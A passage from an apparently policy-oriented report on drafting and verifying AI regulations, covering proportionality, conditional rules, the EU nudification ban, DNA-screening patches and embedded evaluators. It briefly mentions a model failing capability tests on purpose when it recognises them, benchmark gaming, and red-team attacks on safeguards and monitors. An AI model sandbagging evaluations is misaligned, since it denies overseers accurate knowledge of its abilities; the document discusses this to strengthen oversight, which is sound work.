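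For the supplier fraud, gathering evidence first is easy and probably sufficient. Developers could report how many accounts they closed for impersonating suppliers, and banks could report the losses. For severe harms, gathering evidence gives earlier warning than waiting for victims, but information alone doesn't prevent the harm. If a report shows that a model can help make a pathogen more dangerous, but the developer is still allowed to publish the weights the next day, the report has achieved very little. Rules about such risks also need to require developers to act on the findings.

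### Proportionality

Under European law, a measure goes too far unless it is suitable, necessary and balanced, as Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) explain in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. A measure is suitable if it is at least minimally effective in achieving a legitimate aim, necessary if nothing less restrictive would work equally well, and balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit.

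Their article in *Science* applies the test to one kind of requirement, the duty to evaluate general-purpose models for systemic risks. They judge an evaluation's suitability by whether it is realistic, sensitive to changes in the model's performance, specific to the risk, and scientifically rigorous. They measure its burden by the resources it takes and how far it interferes with the developer's business. Several of them work at the EU's AI Office but write in a personal capacity.

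Expensive tests are not always worth it, so they suggest testing in tiers. Their example is a criminal who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval, the cheapest of the three sets of tests they consider, gives the model the code that contains a planted flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in reality, so the regulator might stop there. If the model succeeds, the regulator could require BountyBench, which is closer to what security experts do, or CyberGym, which covers more flaws and seems to cost the most.

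The same legal test is useful for other requirements. For example, the rule on comparing conversations might be suitable because it would stop some frauds, but it would be unnecessary if banks could stop just as many at a lower cost by checking the payee's name against the name on the account. A legislator who looked only at AI companies would miss this alternative.

Proportionality is easiest to apply to frequent harms, where both the benefit and the burden can be measured in money. For severe harms, Mougan and colleagues combine it with the precautionary principle, which also binds EU authorities, and give considerable weight to continuing the tests until the evaluators are confident enough in their estimate. The cheapest tier of tests is the weak point, because a model that recognises a test might fail it on purpose, and a developer might fail to draw out the model's full ability. When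 the possible harm is severe, the regulator should therefore sometimes run the expensive test even if the cheap one found no problem.

The paper acknowledges that weighing information against burden is still an open problem and requires a value judgement. Two regulators could apply all three parts of the test correctly and still reach different decisions.

### When the fraud rule pays for itself

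For the supplier fraud, the legislator can weigh the rule's costs and benefits in dollars, using invented figures. Suppose the assistant still adds $0.5 million to yearly losses, and the rule on comparing conversations would halve that, saving $0.25 million a year. The rule would cost $0.4 million a year, made up of $0.1 million for engineers and computing and $0.3 million in lost time and business for honest users. It would therefore cost $0.15 million a year more than it saves.

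That result depends on the number of frauds. With 1,000 attempts a year, the rule saves $250 per attempt. Its cost stays about the same however many fraudsters there are, because it comes from running the program and from mistakes about honest users. So:

break-even attempts = yearly cost / saving per attempt = $400,000 / $250 = 1,600

The rule is worthwhile only if there are more than 1,600 attempts a year. Changing one assumption at a time shows how much this threshold could change.

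| Assumption | Yearly cost | Saving per attempt | Break-even attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $0.4 million | $250 | 1,600 |
| The assistant adds $1.0 million to losses, the top of the earlier range | $0.4 million | $500 | 800 |
| Fraudsters can switch to an open-weight model | $0.4 million | $50 | 8,000 |
| Honest users lose only $0.1 million | $0.2 million | $250 | 800 |

Making fewer mistakes about honest users lowers the break-even point as much as doubling the benefit does, so a better detector might make a bad rule worthwhile. The legislator should also compare the rule with other measures. Helping banks recover half of every loss would save $750 per attempt, so if it cost the same as the rule, it would break even at about 530 attempts.

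For a rare disaster, the same method gives a break-even probability. Suppose a rule costs $20 million a year and halves the chance of an attack that would do $100 billion in damage. The rule is worth its cost if the yearly chance of the attack without it is above 1 in 2,500. An expert who believes the chance is 1 in 500 would strongly support the rule, while one who believes it is 1 in 50,000 would consider the rule a waste. The calculation puts a dollar value on lives and doesn't account for disasters from which a society may never recover. It is useful mainly for showing how small a probability can justify a fairly cheap rule.

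### Requirements that depend on a finding

A legislature that expects fraud to grow doesn't have to choose between acting now and doing nothing. It can pass a conditional requirement, which takes effect only when a stated finding occurs. For the supplier fraud, it might read:

*If banks record more than 1,600 attempts at supplier fraud with AI assistants within 12 months, developers must start comparing conversations across each account within 90 days.*

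Bommasani and colleagues proposed a blueprint of this kind, which would match conditions, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, with possible policy responses. Its main attraction is that people can agree on it even if they disagree about the future. Someone who expects little fraud loses almost nothing by accepting the rule, because they don't expect it to take effect.

The condition has to be something that people can observe. If banks notice only a quarter of attempts, the requirement in the example above would take effect at 6,400 attempts instead of 1,600. The legislature should lower the threshold or have somebody estimate the attempts that banks miss.

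For severe harms, the condition should come from the upper rows of the evidence table, such as a capability test or a safeguard failure. It also has to occur early enough to leave time to respond. If a safeguard takes six months to build and the condition occurs only one month before the danger, the safeguard won't be ready in time.

A requirement that applies only once a model is found to have reached some limit also gives developers a reason to avoid finding that out. A company that runs its own tests could use weak ones, or stop testing as its model approached the limit. Outside testing would help, and so would applying the requirement unless the developer can show that its model is below the limit. Company frameworks already contain many conditional promises, but a condition in law is probably worth more, because a company can rewrite its own policy, as four did with their promises to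 pause.

### The EU ban on AI-generated intimate imagery

The EU recently added a requirement that can be used to test the six questions. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the amended AI Act prohibits AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's consent. This prohibition and another on AI-generated child sexual abuse material apply from 2 December 2026.

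#### What legislators relied on

The incident that led to the ban began in late December 2025, when the social network X introduced picture editing with its chatbot, Grok, and users created large numbers of sexualised images of women and girls without their consent. MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026) reports that 57 members of the European Parliament asked for a ban in mid-January. The Commission was supposed to review the Act's list of prohibited practices every year, but had missed its first deadline the previous August.

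The most prominent estimate came from the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Eunews reports it as 3 million sexually explicit images and 20,000 artificial depictions of child sexual abuse in eleven days. In May, Euronews (2026) quoted claims that women and girls make up 99% of deepfake victims and that AI-generated child abuse imagery has risen 26,385% since 2024 (printed as "26.385%"). A rise that large implies a very small starting number, so it shows rapid growth but not how common the imagery is.

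The legislators' official reasons for the ban, in the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), contain neither these figures nor any others. They refer to the "widespread use" of such systems and the spread of "nudification" apps, but don't mention Grok. The legislators clearly reacted to the Grok case, but those reasons don't show that they relied on a particular estimate.

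#### What existing law missed

*EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) compared the existing laws while the ban was still a proposal. Seck and Maier work at the European branch of CDT, which campaigns for digital rights.

| Law | What it covered | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Platforms must remove illegal content they know about, and the largest must assess risks before adding features | Separate apps that only create images |
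| Directive on violence against women, from 2027 | Creating such images and then making them public | Images that nobody publishes, and the companies that supply the tools |
| AI Act before the amendment | Labels on deepfakes; the code of practice names such imagery as a risk to consider | Smaller models, and developers that choose not to address the risk |

Unlike the apps, the Grok case on X was at least partly an enforcement gap. Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps* reports that the Commission called the creation of the Grok images illegal under existing rules and opened an investigation in January. In *MEPs press European Commission for clarity on legality of deepfake apps*, Andrews reports that a Commission official said investigations take long because companies challenge the procedure. The official could not say when this one would end, and he thought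 a ban on the apps themselves might be a matter for the AI Act. A former adviser who had helped negotiate that Act said nobody had envisioned such a ban.

Governments disagreed about how much the new rule would add. The Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) shows that Belgium supported the rule because the law needed to protect people before the harm occurred. Slovenia supported the aim but warned against duplicating EU law, and Finland opposed anything that could delay the rest of the package.

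#### How the ban does on the six questions

People had already caused harm in this way, so there is no doubt that it can happen. Existing rules covered part of the risk, as the table shows, and the clearest gap was for separate apps.

The marginal risk is less certain, because people could already edit photographs by hand or with other AI tools. Hand editing could hardly have produced three million images in eleven days, or about 270,000 a day, but nobody seems to have estimated how many people would have used another AI tool instead. The possibility that they would have switched is a good argument for a rule that covers every provider instead of one aimed at X.

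The ban addresses the cause better than some early drafts would have. Agence Europe's *France and Spain want to amend AI Act* quotes February proposals against systems "intended to" generate such content, which a general assistant like Grok arguably is not. The rule the European Union adopted also covers systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material and lack reasonable and adequate safeguards. But it applies only to realistic depictions of intimate parts or sexual activity. Seck and Maier point out that many of the Grok images showed women in bikinis and would not necessarily fall under the ban. The estimate of 3 million therefore does not measure what the ban would have prevented.

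Some of the drawbacks are hard to predict. Providers have to block prohibited images without blocking lawful ones, and Seck and Maier worry that checking consent could threaten privacy, especially for sex workers. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), in *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus*, support safeguards but warn against overburdening open-source developers. The final text reduces some of these drawbacks. It exempts medical uses and consensual images, and under it, which corrections are reasonable depends partly on how a system is released.

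EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, accepts that the harm is real but criticises legislators for rushing the ban through an unrelated package when the Act already had a review procedure. A proper review might have produced the missing estimates. But the Commission had already missed one review. The harm is also frequent, and victims cannot easily undo it once an image has spread, so waiting for better figures does more damage here than it would for the supplier fraud.

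Legislators don't state in those recitals what result would show that the ban was unnecessary. For intimate images of adults, the ban would be unnecessary if enforcement against platforms and the app stores' own rules had already ended nearly all of the abuse before December. It is hard to think of a comparable result for child sexual abuse material. Legislators would presumably prohibit systems built to produce it even if very few people used them, so that part of the ban rests on a value judgement that no trial result could refute.

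## Writing the requirement and checking that it closes the gap

A good requirement is specific enough that a company and its critics would agree on whether the company had met it. Many existing commitments are too vague for that. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's framework: "when available and feasible, OpenAI will work with third-parties to independently evaluate models". OpenAI decides what is feasible, so it could keep this promise without letting outsiders test a model. Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise outside evaluations "as appropriate". The EU's code of practice is also vague. It calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators but, as *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out, doesn't specify what this means in practice.

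### The parts of a testable requirement

A testable requirement has seven parts. Suppose an analyst has shown that outsiders often finish testing a model only after the developer's own staff have used it widely, and that this leaves too much risk. OpenAI's promise could then become a requirement that closes this gap:

| Part | OpenAI's promise | Rewritten requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | OpenAI | Every developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue |
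| Stage | Not stated | Before more than 100 employees can use the model |
| Trigger | Outside testing is "available and feasible" | The model beats the developer's earlier models on an agreed test of fraud or hacking ability |
| Result | An evaluation takes place | At most 1% of the testers' attempts at misuse succeed |
| Evidence | Not stated | A report on every attempt, the testers' access and any weakness that remains |
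| Who verifies | Not stated | A regulator, which picks the testers from an approved list |
| Review | Not stated | Every 12 months, and within 30 days of a serious incident |

The numbers are invented except the revenue limit, which MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) gives for Illinois's new audit duty.

Drafters most often get the result wrong. OpenAI promised only to run the evaluation, so it could get a terrible score and release the model anyway. The rewritten version sets a limit. It should also bar more employees from getting access to a model that fails until the developer has repaired the weakness and the testers have tried again.

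By the 3/*n* rule, testers need about 300 independent attempts without a success to support a 1% limit on the success rate. If one attempt succeeds, they need about 473 in total. They should choose the number of attempts before they start, because otherwise they could keep testing until the results happened to look good.

Companies sometimes have a decent reason for vague wording. Many assessors are small organisations that could easily become financially dependent on the companies they assess, according to Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI*. If there are too few good testers, a strict rule could delay every model or push developers towards bad ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar criticism of OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, which lists obligations that have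 to happen in sequence without stating their prerequisites. A legislator can deal with this by writing the sequence into the law. For example, the law could require the regulator to approve at least five testing organisations by a certain date, and the duty on developers could start six months later. That is more honest than writing "when feasible", because everyone can see which step is late.

Secrecy is a weaker excuse for not publishing a limit. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* notes that the US government has for decades published the thresholds in its export controls, such as encryption key strength, while keeping its assessment methods classified. A regulator could likewise publish the 1% limit without publishing the attacks its testers use.

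### Matching the safeguards to the risk

A single standard for safeguards will be too strict for a weak model or too lax for a strong one. Paired thresholds avoid this problem by tying a measured level of risk to a measured level of control. Campos and colleagues call these two measures key risk indicators and key control indicators.

For the supplier fraud, the measure of risk could be the yearly losses that the assistant would add without safeguards. The measure of control would be the share of those losses that the safeguards prevent. If the company tolerates a certain amount of added losses, then:

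required reduction = 1 − (tolerated losses / losses added without safeguards)

In the earlier estimate, the unprotected assistant added $2.0 million a year in losses, and the company tolerated $0.75 million. The safeguards therefore have to prevent at least 1 − (0.75/2.0), or 62.5%, of the added losses. They reduce these losses by 75%, to $0.5 million, so the assistant meets the requirement. The next table shows what happens if the company keeps the same safeguards on stronger models.

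| Losses added without safeguards | Reduction required | Losses added if safeguards prevent 75% | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | None | $0.125 million | Yes |
| $2.0 million | 62.5% | $0.5 million | Yes |
| $3.0 million | 75% | $0.75 million | Just |
| $4.0 million | 81% | $1.0 million | No |

In the last row the assistant fails although nobody has weakened its safeguards. A promise to "maintain our current protections" would have missed this.

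Company frameworks usually set a capability threshold that triggers safeguards, but not the level of control those safeguards must achieve. In the practice that the Frontier Model Forum describes, developers use their own judgement to decide that level. Stelling and colleagues looked for measurable targets that would specify it, but found few.

Dollars are a poor measure for biological risks, but the same structure works with other units. For example, if novices complete a laboratory task twice as often with the unprotected model as without it, the rule could require safeguards that a skilled red team can't get past in 200 hours. The rule also needs a default for when no known safeguard is good enough. Normally, the developer wouldn't offer the capability. For open-weight models, only safeguards that still work on a downloaded copy should count.

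### The Paraphrase Project

In one well-documented case, researchers found a gap in the software that screens DNA orders, repaired most of it and then tested the repair. Companies that make DNA to order use this software to check whether an order contains genes for dangerous proteins, such as toxins. In 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft began to ask whether AI tools for designing proteins could alter a toxin so that it kept its structure, and perhaps its function, but the software no longer recognised it. They also asked whether they could quietly get the software repaired. In a first simulation with a single toxin, most of the altered versions might have evaded the screening, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*.

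The full study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in October 2025. The team tested four screening tools on 72 harmful proteins and on altered versions of them, roughly 76,000 according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. The tools flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the altered versions, and not every tool could detect them reliably. The team then developed patches. The preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, reports that the tools afterwards detected an average of 97% of the altered versions that seemed more likely to keep their natural function.

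The 97% applies only to those more worrying versions, so it does not mean that 3% of all 76,000, or about 2,300, still got through. It is also an average over the tools. Three tools that detected 99% and one that detected 91% would average 97%, and a criminal who knew this would order from a company that used the weakest one. A requirement should therefore set a minimum detection rate for each tool.

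The remaining 3% may be less dangerous than it sounds, because the team designed the proteins on computers and never made them. A laboratory study of harmless proteins, cited in the team's later paper, suggests that the design tools tested may not be good enough to produce a protein that both works and gets past the updated software. Orders for dangerous proteins are also very rare. James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience, one of the researchers, said that "close to zero" people had tried to produce malicious proteins.

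#### Telling the right people first

The team handled the weakness as security engineers handle a new software flaw. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) reports that the researchers first contacted trusted organisations, including the industry's International Gene Synthesis Consortium, and alerted biosecurity experts in federal agencies. They worked discreetly for ten months and published only after the patches existed. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, they considered a person who could repeat the experiment within a few hours already close enough to the problem to be told about it.

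This order seems right when the people who can repair a weakness are few and easy to reach. But DNA companies that weren't told about the weakness could not protect themselves in the meantime. Anyone who finds a similar gap should probably set a publication deadline at the start, so that one slow company cannot indefinitely delay warning the others.

#### A repair outside the AI model

The researchers closed this gap without changing any AI model. The design tools were open source, so nobody could have withdrawn them, and biologists use them to develop medicines. The DNA companies were in a much better position to act because, as IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* points out, an order shows both what somebody wants and who wants it. The bank has a similar advantage in the supplier fraud. When drafters fill in the first part of a requirement, they should start with whoever can stop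 the harm, which may not be an AI company.

#### Testing the repair again

*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, July 2026) reports how the four patched tools did on a harder version of the problem. Two still performed well without further changes. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous sequences and the other flagged too many harmless ones. Upgraded versions of both did better.

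This second test showed that a repair can work on the original problem and still fail on a closely related one. Anyone checking a new requirement should therefore include variations that the developer has not seen. Some of the paper's authors are from companies that make or use the screening software, so a test by outsiders would be stronger evidence. The authors expect this type of screening to become less effective as design tools improve, and they report that alternatives that predict what a sequence does are not yet ready for use.

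#### Did screening become compulsory?

There is no clear sign that it did. DNA screening began as a voluntary industry standard in 2009, according to *ADAPT*, and the consortium has updated its protocol twice since. The *Science* paper, as quoted in a summary by IDT, one of the participating companies, describes the American government as giving companies incentives to screen. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Homology Trap*, a forecast from May 2026, treats S.3741, the American bill that would make screening mandatory, as still in committee.

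Good software also does little if a company doesn't act on its results. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* describes a separate red-team study in which nearly all the DNA companies tested, including most of the consortium members tested, filled a hazardous order from a fictitious organisation. The patches dealt with a strength gap in the software, but they could not make companies use it or check their customers. *Beyond sequence similarity* treats customer checks as an independent safeguard that cannot replace screening the sequence.

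A requirement based on these findings would make every company that sells synthetic DNA screen each order before shipping it. It would set a minimum detection rate and a maximum false alarm rate for each screening tool, and require checks on customers. Companies would have to retest their screening tools whenever a much better design tool appeared.

### Who can check compliance

Internal auditors are employees who check the work of other teams. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) argues that internal auditors can complement external evaluations by giving boards and regulators more confidence in a company's controls against catastrophic risk. They already work inside the company and can check all year round. A routine check could have found, for instance, that many of OpenAI's test environments shared one set of login details. But their employer can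 ignore what they find, so they should report to the board, and the regulator should be able to read their reports.

Outside auditors have less reason to please the company's managers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a system for such audits. According to MINT Research, the paper defines four levels of assurance and argues that a credible audit needs deep, secure access to non-public information. From January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries. The value of these audits is limited by the quality of the commitments they check.

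#### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators work inside the developer's offices with access similar to an employee's. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. In the first such assessment of an AI company's internal systems, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that this revealed several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach, with more limited access. They could not query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

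Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The developer could redact narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether the redactions affected the conclusions. A named senior employee would have to respond to the findings, and serious unresolved problems would go to the board and eventually to the government.

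Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests organising the work around specific safety claims by the developer, which evaluators try to verify or falsify. A testable requirement supplies such a claim. Apollo, which is preparing to do this kind of work, warns that the assessments may have little value if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

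Both proposals deal mainly with what AI systems do inside the company, not with misuse by customers. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the six METR evaluators at Anthropic can see most of what a colleague working on risk would see, but not customer data. They could therefore read the code of a program that compares conversations across accounts, but not check whether it catches real fraudsters. To test this, evaluators could set up accounts that commit the invented fraud, without telling the staff who run the program. Alternatively, a regulator could inspect a sample of real cases under strict privacy rules.

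#### Who controls the evaluators

Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators. METR, in the top tier, can publish without the company's approval, subject to limited redactions, and may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, need approval to publish. Terms like these were in dispute until recently. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* carries a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

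Evaluators' financial ties to the company are another problem. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly pay Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own condition that evaluators should not depend on it financially. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a company this way while having other significant business with it.

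OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's pledge to give them employee-level access. Since no law defines that level, OpenAI can decide what to offer.

A serious risk needs more than one kind of verifier. Internal auditors can check routine compliance every week, embedded evaluators can look for problems that no rule covers, and outside auditors can check once a year that the company kept its commitments. A government body should have the power to see all three sets of findings. Britain's AI Security Institute still lacks this power, although *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities before deployment.

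### Putting SB 53 into practice

With SB 53, California is testing whether a law can work when companies write much of its content. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the law is meant to produce evidence for later policies. It relies on developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies the means to check their claims.

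The report lists decisions California still has to make, including which companies the policies should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort information about incidents. The level of detail may matter most for closing gaps. A developer can be fined for violating its own framework, so a precise promise creates a legal risk that a vague one doesn't. Unless California asks for a minimum level of detail, the law may encourage companies to promise less. Officials could ask every developer to cover the seven parts of a testable requirement in its framework and let the developer choose most of the content.

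If officials receive 400 incident reports in a year and can investigate only 20, they need a rule for choosing. Ranking the reports by severity alone would put near misses last, so it would be sensible to reserve some investigations for incidents that caused little harm but got past a safeguard that other developers also use.

Singer and colleagues also think California has to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They call the law a critical first step that should not be the last. This assessment is fair, although some contributors now have a stake in the outcome. Since working on the report, one has joined the California office that receives incident reports, one has joined Anthropic and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

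### What can go wrong after adoption

A company can comply fully with a requirement that does no good or causes new problems. Someone should therefore measure the harm and the possible side effects before the requirement takes effect, so that later figures can be compared with them.

#### Honest users get blocked

Even an accurate detector can block more honest users than criminals when criminals are rare. Suppose a developer has 2 million business accounts, of which 1,000 belong to fraudsters. Its program catches 90% of the fraudsters and wrongly flags only 0.1% of honest businesses. It will block 900 fraudsters and about 2,000 honest businesses, so more than two thirds of the blocked accounts are honest. Cutting the rate of wrong flags to 0.01% would reduce the number of honest businesses blocked to about 200.

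DNA screening has the same problem. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a study of BLAST, a common tool for comparing sequences, in which an average of 34% of results wrongly indicated a similarity to dangerous sequences.

The developer should measure the share of honest users it blocks, how long they wait to regain access, and how many leave. Counting successful appeals isn't enough because many people never appeal, so a reviewer should also examine a random sample of the blocked accounts.

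#### Misuse moves elsewhere

If one assistant blocks a fraudster, they may switch to another, as the covert platform in Anthropic's biological cases did when Claude would have refused. A developer that counts only the fraud on its own service will then report a success even though the victims are no better off.

The regulator should instead measure total fraud, and estimate how much of it has moved:

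share displaced = rise in fraud elsewhere / fall in fraud on the models the rule covers

If successful frauds with the covered assistants fall from 30 to 10 a year, while those with open-weight models rise from 5 to 20, the share displaced is 15/20, or 75%. The rule has prevented five frauds a year rather than 20. Some of the rise might have happened anyway, so the regulator should compare it with the trend in a similar kind of fraud that the rule doesn't affect. Investigators can also record which tools the fraudsters they catch used. If the share displaced is high, that is a reason to extend the rule or move it to someone all the fraudsters have to deal with, such as the banks.

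#### The test becomes the target

Once a model must pass a test before release, the company has a reason to raise the score by any means available. For example, it might train the model on the test's prompts, which would raise the score without reducing the danger.

A regulator can detect this by keeping a second, secret test of equal difficulty. If a model refuses 99% of harmful prompts in the published test but only 80% in the secret one, the 19-point difference measures how inflated the published score is. The secret test also becomes less reliable with use, so the regulator has to replace it regularly. In *The Law of Evaluation*, Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue more generally that static benchmarks and short-term tests reveal little about real-world performance, and that the law should require continuing evaluation. The regulator should therefore also check whether better scores go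 along with fewer incidents and lower losses.

#### The reason for the rule disappears

A rule can become unnecessary because the danger has passed, but it can also stay in force after the danger has changed. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) reports that rapid progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially because risks now emerge earlier, during development. A rule that applied only at release could miss these risks even if every developer followed it.

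Drafters can reduce this problem by specifying the result instead of the method. If a law required DNA companies to compare orders with a list of known dangerous sequences, the companies might still be making that comparison after design tools had made it useless. A law that required them to detect a certain share of dangerous test orders would let them change methods. A timetable can also help. The American screening framework of 2024 recommended a stricter standard from October 2026, which gave companies two years to prepare.

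The number of attempts that a safeguard blocks is a poor measure of whether anyone still needs it. If the number falls to zero, criminals may have lost interest, the safeguard may be deterring them, or they may have found a way around it. To tell these apart, a red team should repeat the original attack with the safeguard on and with it off. If the attack fails both times, the safeguard is probably no longer necessary against that attack. If it succeeds both times, the safeguard has stopped working. If it succeeds only with the safeguard off, the rule requiring the safeguard should stay.

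A review date doesn't guarantee a review. The European Commission, for example, missed its first deadline for reviewing prohibited AI practices. The rule should therefore say what happens if nobody carries out the review. A costly rule against a frequent and recoverable harm, such as the supplier fraud, can reasonably expire. A rule against a severe and irreversible harm should continue until somebody shows that it is no longer needed.
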